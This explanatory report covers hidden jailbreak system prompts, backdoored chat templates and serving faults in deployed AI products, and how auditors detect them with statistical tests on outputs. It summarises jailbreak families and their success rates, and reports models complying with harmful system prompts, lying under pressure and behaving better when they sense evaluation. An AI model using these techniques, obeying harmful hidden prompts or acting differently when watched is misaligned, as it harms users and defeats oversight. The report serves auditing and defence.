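# Hidden Jailbreak System Prompts and Misconfigured Components in Deployed AI Products: How They Arise and How to Detect Them from Outputs

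## The parts of a deployed AI product and what an outsider can see

A deployed AI product is a language model together with everything a company puts around it before the public can use it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training. Given some text, a computer uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To turn the model into a chatbot or an API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests), the company adds instructions the user never sees, formatting rules, servers and filters. All of these affect the answer, and the company can change any of them overnight without changing the product's name.

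*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists several changes that a provider may make without telling its customers: cheaper compressed versions of the model, harmful extra training, system prompts that unlock forbidden behaviour, and misconfigured components that the provider itself hasn't noticed. "Provider" here means whoever runs the product, whether that is the model's developer, a hosting company, an app maker or a reseller. Hidden prompts and misconfigured servers don't change the model's weights, and people outside the company usually have little besides the outputs to go on.

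### One request, step by step

Suppose a recipe app has a chat window. The app's maker pays a reseller for access to a model, the reseller passes requests on to a host, and the host runs weights that a developer published for anyone to download. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias and system prompts, calls this kind of arrangement a supply chain of prompts, in which each company can add instructions that are hidden from the user and usually from the other companies.

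The app first puts a system prompt in front of the question, which is text from the operator that instructs the model. The recipe app's system prompt might read "You are a cookery assistant. Answer in one sentence." The ones an Icelandic hobbyist extracted from several popular chatbots were much longer, at 2,300 to 27,000 words, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek news article that draws on the Washington Post. Companies like system prompts because editing one is much quicker than retraining the model. After Grok produced antisemitic output in July 2025, for example, xAI deleted a line from its system prompt.

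Developers also train models to rank the operator's text above the user's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, then OpenAI's system messages, then instructions from the customer building on the API, then the user's instructions. The *Model Spec* also acknowledges that API customers may not know OpenAI's system messages exist, and that users may not know about those messages or the API customer's instructions. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

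The host's software now has to turn system prompt and question into a single string, because all a language model can do is continue a text. The rule for doing this is the chat template. It marks off each part with control tokens, which the model has learned in training to treat as signs of who is speaking. With those signs put into plain words, the string for the egg question looks like this:

> (start of system message) You are a cookery assistant. Answer in one sentence. (end of message) (start of user message) How long should I boil an egg? (end of message) (start of assistant message)

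The string ends there so that the model will continue it with an answer. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that without the last marker, some models continue the user's message instead. Different models are trained with different markers, even when they descend from the same base model, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

A template is a small program that can add text to the prompt. The sample template in AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, a guide for customers of Amazon's hosting service Bedrock, inserts "You are a helpful assistant." whenever a conversation arrives without a system prompt, so an app maker who sends no system prompt may have one anyway. Templates are also distributed with the model's weights. Developers mostly release their models at full precision, and volunteers repackage them into the compressed files that people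 run, so the volunteers could have altered the template. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that an altered template can place hidden instructions ahead of the operator's system prompt without any change to the weights. They counted over 1.8 million files in the dominant format on Hugging Face in April 2026, with 3,130 distinct templates among them.

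The next step is routing, which determines which machine handles the request and sometimes which version of the model. A large host has many servers, with some differences in chips or software, and a reseller may switch between hosts as prices change. Bugs also occur at this step. Zhu and colleagues cite a bug report that the server in LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, ignored the model name in a request if only one model was running.

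The chosen machine holds the model's weights, which may be quantized, meaning stored at lower numerical precision to save memory. Nine billion weights take up 18 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. This rounding changes the token probabilities, usually more at 4 bits than at 8.

The sampling settings then determine how the software picks a token from those probabilities. The main one is temperature. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* the software uses *p* raised to the power 1/*T*, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Three candidates at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the answer should be the same every time, but it often isn't. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues,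 2026) points out that hosts process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the servers are, and that the batch size can slightly change the results of the arithmetic.

Last, an output filter, often a separate, smaller model, may check the answer and block or replace it. So a refusal on the screen may come from the filter, and if the filter crashes, it can look from outside as if the model has stopped refusing. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI withholds that text, though it may show a summary.

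| Step | Who can change it | Would the user be told? |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The user; the app, which may cut old messages from a long conversation | Often not about the cuts |
| System prompt | Developer, host, reseller, app maker | Rarely; a few companies publish part of theirs |
| Chat template | Developer, whoever repackaged the weights, host, sometimes the app maker | No |
| Routing | Host, reseller, app maker | Seldom |
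| Weights | Developer, whoever repackaged them, host | Usually about a new version, often not about quantization |
| Sampling settings | Host and app maker; API customers choose some of their own | API customers know what they asked for, chatbot users don't |
| Output filter | Developer, host, app maker | Only if a notice replaces the answer |

System prompts, templates and settings are mostly text files. An employee with the right access can rewrite them in a minute, and so can an intruder who has stolen that access. Companies have little duty to disclose such changes. OpenAI promises further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour in its own consumer products, for instance through system messages. It encourages its API customers to do the same but doesn't require it, so the developer of a recipe app built on that API could disclose nothing without breaking the policy.

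### User jailbreaks, provider jailbreaks and faults

A jailbreak is text that gets a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. In the familiar kind, a user types the text into their own conversation. The provider can find it in the logs, and anyone else who makes the same request without the jailbreak still gets a refusal.

If the provider instead puts similar text in the system prompt, the model complies with plainly worded harmful requests from everyone on that endpoint (one address at which a provider serves one named model). The jailbreak also has the extra authority that models are trained to give operators. The product's users may not know that anything about it is unusual.

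A serving fault is an unintended error. A template might drop the operator's safety instructions, or the filter might go down, letting harmful answers through without a jailbreak. Other faults only lower the quality of answers. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse.

An auditor looking for a provider's jailbreak should keep jailbreak text out of the test requests, since that text alone may explain why the model complies. If the model complies with a plain request that it used to refuse, something has changed on the provider's side. It is much harder to tell a hidden jailbreak from a lost safety instruction, because both can produce the same answer.

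A user can also be a provider. People who build custom assistants, such as OpenAI's custom GPTs, write their own system prompts, and anyone who shares such an assistant is a provider to everyone else who uses it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think of system prompts, describes these builders as novice developers.

### The chatbot and the API

A company's chatbot and its API can run the same model weights with different system prompts. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the text that opens every conversation in the Claude apps, and notes that updates to it don't apply to the API. For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version, used in some chats with web search off. Other chats use unpublished versions, so turning on web search in the app can change the prompt being tested.

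It isn't clear how much the published prompts leave out. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, compared five published Claude prompts with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Safety policy took up about a third of the published words and 9% of the leaked ones, where instructions for using tools dominated. In four of the five pairs, most of the published text appeared word for word in the leaked file, which is some evidence that the leaks are genuine. Nobody has verified the rest of the leaked text, which averages about 17,000 words per prompt.

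API requests may also contain hidden text. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported in August what looked like a hidden prompt in GPT-5's API, apparently ranking above the instructions he had supplied, and asked OpenAI to document it. He was guessing about the ranking, but OpenAI states in the *Model Spec* that it may insert system messages into API requests.

If an auditor finds that an API reliably refuses a set of dangerous requests, that is evidence about the weights and any prompt the API adds. It is weak evidence about the chatbot, whose prompt could make refusals more or less likely, and weaker still about a third company's app built on the same model. The auditor has to test the product people use, in the configuration they use.

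### What the auditor holds

Many auditors can see only the model's text output. They pay for each call and get one answer, sampled from all those the model might have given, so they have to send a prompt many times to estimate how often the model refuses it. Leshin and colleagues work with this level of access and use 800 short requests for one snapshot of an endpoint.

Some endpoints also return logprobs. A logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token, so a token with probability 0.6 has a logprob of about −0.51. With logprobs, one call can show probabilities that would take many calls to estimate from text alone. Endpoints tend to return them for only a few of the most likely tokens, such as the top five, and a dishonest provider could misreport them.

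The best-placed auditor also has a reference model, a trusted copy of the claimed model running on the auditor's own machine with known settings. The auditor can generate any number of answers with it and compute the exact probability, under the reference model, of any answer the endpoint returns. This only works for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. For a closed model, the auditor can instead use a baseline, a set of outputs recorded earlier from the same endpoint. A baseline can reveal changes since the recording, but not problems that already existed then.

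Even if the weights are open and nothing is wrong with the recipe app, its answers will differ from those of a bare reference model, which lacks the app's system prompt. The comparison makes sense when an endpoint claims to serve the plain model, or when the auditor knows the legitimate prompt and can give it to the reference model.

### Deciding whether a difference is real

Model outputs vary by chance, so two batches of answers from a product will differ somewhat even if nobody has changed it.

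Someone suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it 20 times and gets 15 heads. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, which for 15 or more heads is about 0.021. It isn't the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common loaded coins are.

Before tossing, the tester sets a limit, commonly 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis only if the p-value falls below it. With a limit of 0.05 and 20 tosses, rejection requires at least 15 heads, because a fair coin has a 0.058 probability of giving 14 or more. A fair coin still fails the test 2.1% of the time, which is the false alarm rate. Statistical power is the probability that a loaded coin fails the test. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time fails only 42% of tests with 20 tosses, but about 99% of tests with 100 tosses,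 where the cut-off is 59 heads. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time fails about 6% of tests with 20 tosses, so a pass is almost no evidence that the coin is fair.

Now suppose the tester unknowingly tosses the 70% coin half the time, at random, and a fair coin otherwise. Heads come up 60% of the time overall, and the power of the 20-toss test drops from 42% to 13%. An auditor's test loses power in the same way when a provider sends only part of its traffic to an altered model, or when one server out of several has a fault.

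In an audit with a reference model, the null hypothesis is that endpoint and reference give the same distribution of answers to the same prompts. Zhu and colleagues write it as an equation that must hold for every prompt *x*:

P(*y* | *x*; φ) at the endpoint = P(*y* | *x*; φ) in the reference model

Here *y* is an answer and φ stands for the sampling settings, which are easy to overlook. If the reference runs at a different temperature from the endpoint, the equation fails even without tampering.

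The odds are harder to calculate for whole texts than for coins, so testers often get the p-value by shuffling. Leshin and colleagues measure how far apart two sets of answers are, one recorded earlier and one later. They then pool the answers to each prompt, split them at random into two new sets and measure again, many times over. The p-value is the share of random splits at least as far apart as the real one. If nothing has changed, the labels "earlier" and "later" are arbitrary, and the real split should look much like the random ones. A low p-value is evidence that the outputs have changed, but the cause can be mundane. When the researchers' system flagged the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, Parasail's staff confirmed that a machine had failed and that they had switched hardware suppliers.

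## How a hidden system prompt removes a model's refusals

A chatbot generates a refusal such as "I can't help with that" the same way it generates any other text. Safety training makes such openings very likely after dangerous requests, but other openings remain possible, and their probability depends on all the text that comes before the answer.

That text includes the system prompt. If *s* is the system prompt, *x* the user's message and *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on the tokens of the answer, the probability of the answer is

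P(*y* | *s*, *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *s*, *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *s*, *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *s*, *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The model's weights determine how likely each token is, given the text to the right of the bar. A provider that edits *s* changes that text in every factor without changing the weights. To use invented numbers, 97% of the answers to a request might begin with a refusal under the normal prompt, but only 10% under a hidden one. Each token also depends on the tokens before it, so a prompt that changes the first few words can change the rest of the answer. For example, an answer that begins with step 1 usually goes on to step 2.

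xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) includes a measurement of how much one added line can do. The company ran the model on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to lie, and found a dishonesty rate of 47%. When it added a line to the system prompt telling the model to answer truthfully and not mislead the user, the rate fell to 21%. With reasoning switched off, the same line only brought it down from 63% to 54%. A model that writes out its reasoning can bring up the instruction there before it answers, which may explain the difference. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), on the larger Grok 4, the company notes that the reasoning sometimes mentions acting honestly. A line that encourages harm can reach the answer by the same route.

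### Why operator text outranks user text

Developers train models to favour the operator because businesses couldn't otherwise build products on them. The maker of the recipe app pays for every token and doesn't want users to turn the cookery assistant into a free essay writer. A bank needs its support bot to follow the bank's rules however a customer argues. Operators also have accounts and contracts with the developer, who can cut them off, while the user may be anonymous or may have pasted in a web page containing someone else's instructions.

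OpenAI arranges this by ranking the API customer's instructions above the user's. xAI does it partly by position. In the Grok 4 Fast API, xAI puts its own safety prompt at the start of every conversation and appends the customer's system message to it. It also trains the model to obey further instructions from customers and users unless those instructions violate the policy in the safety prompt.

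The model cannot check who wrote the system message. It has learned to give weight to whatever the control tokens mark as system text, so a malicious operator's instructions get the same weight as an honest one's. Training the model to distrust unusual instructions helps only up to a point, because honest operators also ask for unusual things. A hospital may want frank answers about lethal doses, and a game studio may want a villain who stays in character.

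How much a malicious operator can achieve depends on the other safeguards in place. An operator using a closed API is still subject to the developer's own instructions and filters. An operator who hosts an open-weight model controls the entire prompt and chooses which filters to run, so the model's training is the only obstacle.

### What jailbreak prompts contain

People were sharing jailbreaks online within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared by December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. The communities had labelled 1,405 of these as jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, about one and a half times as long as an ordinary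 prompt.

The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 families and looked closely at the 11 that had at least nine members. The earliest and most widespread family gives the model a persona that supposedly doesn't have to follow the developer's rules, and repeats this claim several times. Other prompts cancel the earlier instructions and supply new ones, or claim that the model is running in a special mode, that the conversation is an exception to the usual ethics, or that it takes place in a fictional world. Some also forbid refusals and require an answer even if the model has to invent it. The longer prompts tend to combine several of these methods.

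Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 families on 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited. They asked every question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 samples. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak, because they included topics it often didn't refuse, such as political lobbying and financial advice. With a jailbreak it answered 69% on average, and with the most effective one 99.8%. People had written these prompts mainly for ChatGPT, but the best of them also succeeded between 91% and 97% of the time on PaLM 2, ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna.

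A provider can try dozens of jailbreaks in private, reword them, and deploy whichever works as its hidden prompt, so the best result matters more than the average. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts tested succeeded less than a tenth of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective ones raised their success rate from 48% to 86%, so the defence had depended heavily on familiar wording.

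Users supplied these jailbreaks, but a provider can easily supply one too. Shen and colleagues saw people on prompt-sharing websites begin to package a jailbreak with a model and offer the two as a service.

### How current models respond to harmful system prompts

The models in that study are long out of date, and developers now train on harmful system prompts. An accident at Anthropic gives some idea of how much this training matters. In its system card for Claude 4 (May 2025), Anthropic reported that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 often complied with harmful system prompts, even in extreme cases like simulated purchases of fentanyl and stolen identities. This compliance consistently required a custom system prompt. In a separate group of tests, typical prompts cast the model as the back end of a medical advice app that sold sham products, and early snapshots complied in almost every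 case.

Anthropic then discovered that it had left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. The company doesn't think the omission was the sole cause, and the repair took several changes to training. The released model's compliance returned to the much lower level of earlier Claude models. Outside testers had also found behaviour in one of the early snapshots that Anthropic called highly concerning. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a LessWrong discussion, reproduces a passage in which the company attributes those findings largely to the snapshot's deference to harmful system prompts.

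According to Anthropic, the final Opus 4 complies "very rarely", and usually only if a harmful system prompt comes with extensive prefill, which is text written in the model's voice for it to continue. With Claude Opus 4.6 and later models, people outside Anthropic generally can't use one form of prefill, an unfinished answer for the model to complete (Anthropic, Opus 5 system card, July 2026). Anyone hosting an open-weight model can still write the beginning of any answer.

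xAI has published rates for jailbreaks in the system message specifically. For Grok 4, xAI wrote harmful queries with clear criminal intent and translated them into several languages, which gave it thousands. It sent them plain, with a jailbreak in the user's message and with a jailbreak in the system message, and had another model grade the answers. The table shows how often each model answered, with the last two rows taken from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

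| Model | Plain request | Jailbreak in user message | Jailbreak in system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 API | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Grok 4.1 answered fewer requests with a jailbreak than without one. Perhaps an obvious jailbreak makes a model trained against jailbreaks more likely to refuse.

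The low numbers in the last column are reassuring about xAI's customers, but they are weaker evidence about xAI itself. For Grok 4 Fast, the company's safety prompt came first and contained a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks, so the test jailbreak had to overcome instructions that took priority over it. Those instructions would be gone if someone at xAI, or an intruder, replaced the safety prompt. The figures also cover only the jailbreaks that xAI chose to test, and a provider would need only one working jailbreak, which might not be among them.

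Later model cards also report low compliance rates, though one rate has risen. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses almost all harmful chat requests even under attack. In the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, compliance with a standard set of jailbreaks is 0.04%, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but compliance on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. xAI ran these tests with its production safeguards in place and gives no separate rate for jailbreaks in the system message.

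Anthropic now measures compliance with harmful system prompts as part of a broad automated audit. For Opus 5, investigator models ran about 3,200 simulated sessions from about 1,600 scenario descriptions. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user and restart the conversation. A judge model then scores each session on several dozen measures, including cooperation with harmful developer instructions. Opus 5 showed no significant regressions in misuse or harmful behaviour. In June 2026, after a similar audit, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was somewhat worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, at resisting harmful system prompts, though the company described such compliance as still rare.

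These scores are averages over all the sessions, many of which have nothing to do with harmful system prompts, so they don't measure the chance that a harmful prompt will work. Getting the worst possible score, 10, in 100 of the 3,200 sessions would raise a model's average by about 0.3 at most. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated modestly increased its cooperation with harmful system prompts.

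Training has evidently made ready-made jailbreaks far less reliable against the leading closed models than they were in 2023. Most of that evidence comes from developers testing their own products, often with protective prompts or filters switched on. It is weak evidence about products built on open-weight models, because whoever hosts the model can leave out those protections and choose one that rarely refuses in the first place. Dolly, an early open model, answered 86% of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions without a jailbreak.

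### Hidden prompt or harmful fine-tuning

A provider can also remove refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case dangerous requests paired with compliant answers. Developers have legitimate reasons to do something similar. Anthropic trains "helpful-only" versions of its models, without the safeguards against harm, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. This training doesn't remove all reluctance. In one biology test of the helpful-only Opus 4, about 2% of the reasoning transcripts included plans to give a less detailed answer because of the potential harm.

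Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service from the developer. The provider has to assemble examples, pay for computing time, test the result and usually load new weights onto its servers. With a hidden prompt, the provider only has to write the text and test it. If a host charged a dollar per million input tokens, adding an average jailbreak of 555 tokens to a million requests would cost $555. The provider could apply the prompt only to certain customers or at certain hours, and could delete it in a minute. Undoing fine-tuning can also be quick if the provider has kept the original weights, but it still has to load them onto every machine.

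Inside the company, fine-tuning leaves behind training data, computing bills and a weights file with a different checksum from the original, whereas a prompt leaves an edit to a configuration file and perhaps a copy in the logs. If a reseller adds the prompt, the company hosting the model receives it with every request and can read it. Users can sometimes get a model to recite its system prompt, but not reliably, because developers train models to resist this. In OpenAI's tests, Claude models resisted such attempts at least as well as OpenAI's best reasoning models.

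The hidden prompt's main weakness is that it must still overcome the developer's safety training. A prompt that works on one version of a model may fail on the next, as many did after the ChatGPT update of November 2023. Fine-tuning can undo that training, so it suits a provider that wants a lasting change and is willing to pay for it. A disgruntled employee or an intruder with an hour's access is more likely to edit the prompt.

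To an outside observer, both alterations appear as a change in the answers. The test by Zhu and colleagues can detect either one, but a positive result doesn't show which occurred.

### Losing a protective prompt

Refusals can also disappear because text is missing from the system prompt. According to xAI, Grok 4 refuses far more harmful requests when the system prompt contains the refusal policy, and it works through the policy in its visible reasoning. SplxAI, a security company, gave Grok 4 with no system prompt 0.42% on its safety rubric, against 18.04% for GPT-4o. A basic system prompt raised Grok 4's score to 98.81%. SplxAI used its own rubric and has an interest in a dramatic result because it offers a tool for hardening system prompts, but xAI also reports that the prompt made a large difference.

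Anthropic has used a system prompt to patch weaknesses that remained after training. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reported some regressions in how the model responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It addressed most of these problems by updating claude.ai's system prompt and planned to address the causes when training later models. Those updates don't apply to the API, so apps built on it may still have the problems unless their developers write an equivalent prompt. The problems could also return on claude.ai if a fault dropped the prompt.

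Losing a protective system prompt can only lower a model's refusal rate to what it would be with no system prompt at all. If an endpoint refuses less often than a reference model with no system prompt, a missing safety instruction can't be the whole explanation. Some other text may be making the model more compliant, or its weights may differ from the reference model's.

### Why harmless answers change too

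A jailbreak in the system prompt is present in every conversation, including those about harmless subjects such as boiling eggs. The most extravagant prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection would have obvious effects even there. One family requires profanity in every sentence, another requires the answer to be told as a story, and a third has two characters give opposing answers. Plainer prompts can also change ordinary answers. An instruction never to refuse or warn may remove caveats from mortgage advice, and an instruction to be thorough may lengthen a recipe. A persona can affect vocabulary and tone on any subject.

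A jailbreak can even cause refusals. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a series of campaign emails, it wrote them in detail. After a jailbreak gave it a sexual persona, it declined because the persona wasn't meant for writing emails.

An auditor can detect small shifts in wording by comparing many answers. Suppose "consult a professional" normally appears in 15 of 60 answers to everyday questions about health and money, but in only 3 of 60 under a hidden prompt. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would appear in about 0.4% of such comparisons. The auditor can use harmless questions, and the requests look like ordinary traffic. Zhu and colleagues also used user-like queries when they tested for three hidden jailbreak prompts.

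A legitimate rewrite of the system prompt would also change tone and length, so a shift in answers to harmless requests isn't evidence of a jailbreak in particular. A short jailbreak prompt that concerns only certain requests may barely change those answers, in which case the auditor has to send requests that the model should refuse.

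## How misconfigured serving components change a model's answers

Providers also change their products' answers by accident. Answers can get worse after an engineer moves traffic to different machines, updates the serving software or copies a setting from another model, even though nobody has changed the weights or written a jailbreak. These faults can occur anywhere in the serving stack, which is everything between the request and the answer except the weights. They often produce no error message, and the endpoint keeps returning fluent text, so the first sign may be users complaining that the model seems less intelligent than it did last week.

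### The wrong model or the wrong server

An API request names the model that should answer it. Zhu and colleagues cite an LM Studio bug that made the server ignore this name if only one model was running. A user called mirpo reported the bug in 2025 as issue 619 on the program's public bug tracker. Someone who asks for a model that isn't loaded gets an answer from the one that is, when an error message would be more useful. An auditor who uses LM Studio for the reference model but forgets to load it may therefore compare the endpoint with a different model and conclude that the provider is cheating.

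The model can also change partway through a task. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *[Bug] Global LLM Model Selection Overrides All Agents*, a user of the coding tool Antigravity describes starting a long task with one model and then selecting another in a second window. The running task in the first window switched to the second model. The suggested cause, that the program kept a single setting for all windows and read it again during the task, is plausible, but this is one user's test.

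The best-documented case of requests going to the wrong server comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025). On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load across its machines unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

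About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that if the wrong server answered one request, it was likely to get the follow-up messages too. The problem was far less common among customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out by 18 September, with Bedrock the last platform to receive it.

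Outside testers would have had trouble catching the error in its first weeks, when 0.8% of requests went to a wrong server. A tester who sent 100 separate requests had a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and would then have had to notice that an answer was worse than it should have been.

Other routing errors are obvious at once. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) reports that on 14 December 2025 a misconfigured network dropped traffic for Opus 4.5 and the Sonnet models. Requests failed, and Anthropic restored the service within 78 minutes. The August error took 30 days to fix. Every misrouted request still got an answer, which probably helped hide the error.

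### The wrong chat template

Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, publishes a test for companies that host the model. The test sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes. It focuses on tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to other software, such as to run a web search.

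vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer tried this test on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. In about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's API had produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones. The same model on vLLM produced 218 valid calls. In most of the remaining cases, the model continued the conversation in plain text without attempting a call and stopped normally, so the server reported no error.

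The main cause was that the prompt lacked the control tokens that open the assistant's turn. Kimi's template added these tokens only if the serving software passed it a certain option. For security reasons, vLLM passed only options that the template function declared by name. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra options, so vLLM silently dropped it, and the prompt ended after the user's message. When the engineer applied the template separately and sent vLLM the finished string, most of the failures disappeared.

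There were two smaller faults. If an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the template copied the list's code notation into the prompt as if someone had typed it. If the model labelled a tool call in a slightly unusual way, vLLM discarded the call, even if it was otherwise correct. Moonshot's API avoids the second problem by rewriting old labels in the conversation before passing it to the model.

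After Moonshot and the engineer repaired the template, the next test produced 1,007 valid tool calls and 318 malformed ones. The malformed calls occurred because the model sometimes called tools that weren't available in that conversation. Moonshot's API has a component that prevents this, but vLLM lacked one. So a host can use the right weights and a correct template and still give different answers from the developer's own service.

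### The wrong settings

The best temperature differs from model to model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) lists default settings for several open-weight models, including temperatures of 0.6 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next-80B, 0.7 for the ordinary version and 1.1 for Seed-OSS-36B. A host that uses one temperature for every model will set it wrong for some. In the earlier example with three candidate tokens, the least likely one, at 10%, would have a probability of about 4% at a temperature of 0.6 and 11% at 1.1. A long answer contains thousands of such choices, so odd words and mistakes accumulate if the temperature is too high. If it is too low, repeated requests get nearly identical answers.

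After Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported strange benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot responded by making its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode, but it can't enforce settings on other companies' servers.

Some models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models let users set reasoning effort to low, medium or high. In August 2025, Microsoft's cloud service Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting, so every request got medium. Customers who had asked for high effort got weaker answers to hard problems and were not notified.

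### Errors in the calculation

Anthropic's other two bugs of 2025 were in the part of the serving system that chooses tokens. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and both bugs affected its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. Neither affected Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms.

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its API. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. It has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

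The last, subtler bug was in the step that discards the least likely candidates before the software picks a token. Claude's servers typically keep the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999. To find these quickly, the TPU servers used an approximate "top-k" operation, which finds the *k* most likely tokens. It was supposed to make mistakes only among very unlikely tokens, where they hardly matter, but the bug sometimes made it drop the most likely token. If it dropped the first of three candidates with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the software would choose the second 75% of the time and the third 25% of the time.

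This bug was hard to find because a workaround for another problem had been hiding it. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, and added the workaround. It later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, had converted some steps to 32 bits, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most likely. In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th) the company deployed new sampling code that fixed the rounding, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. Removing it exposed the fault in the top-k shortcut.

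That fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that fitted the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the problem on that model. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of speed.

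### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the bugs

Users began complaining in early August, but the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. By then three bugs were active, with different symptoms on different platforms. Some users had serious problems while others saw none. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

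Anthropic tests new deployments with benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries them on a small group first. These checks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A wrong token in the middle of a solution may not change the final answer, which is all that many benchmarks score. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the answers behind the complaints. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use and has developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

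The company says it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, but the company's account is unusually specific and includes code that reproduces the top-k fault, so an accident seems much more likely than deliberate cost-cutting. Even with full access to the servers, the people who built the product needed weeks to find these bugs, and an auditor with only the outputs shouldn't expect to do better on similar faults.

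### Later faults in Claude Code

Complaints about Claude Code returned in early 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, the company traced them to three changes, none of them in the model or the API:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
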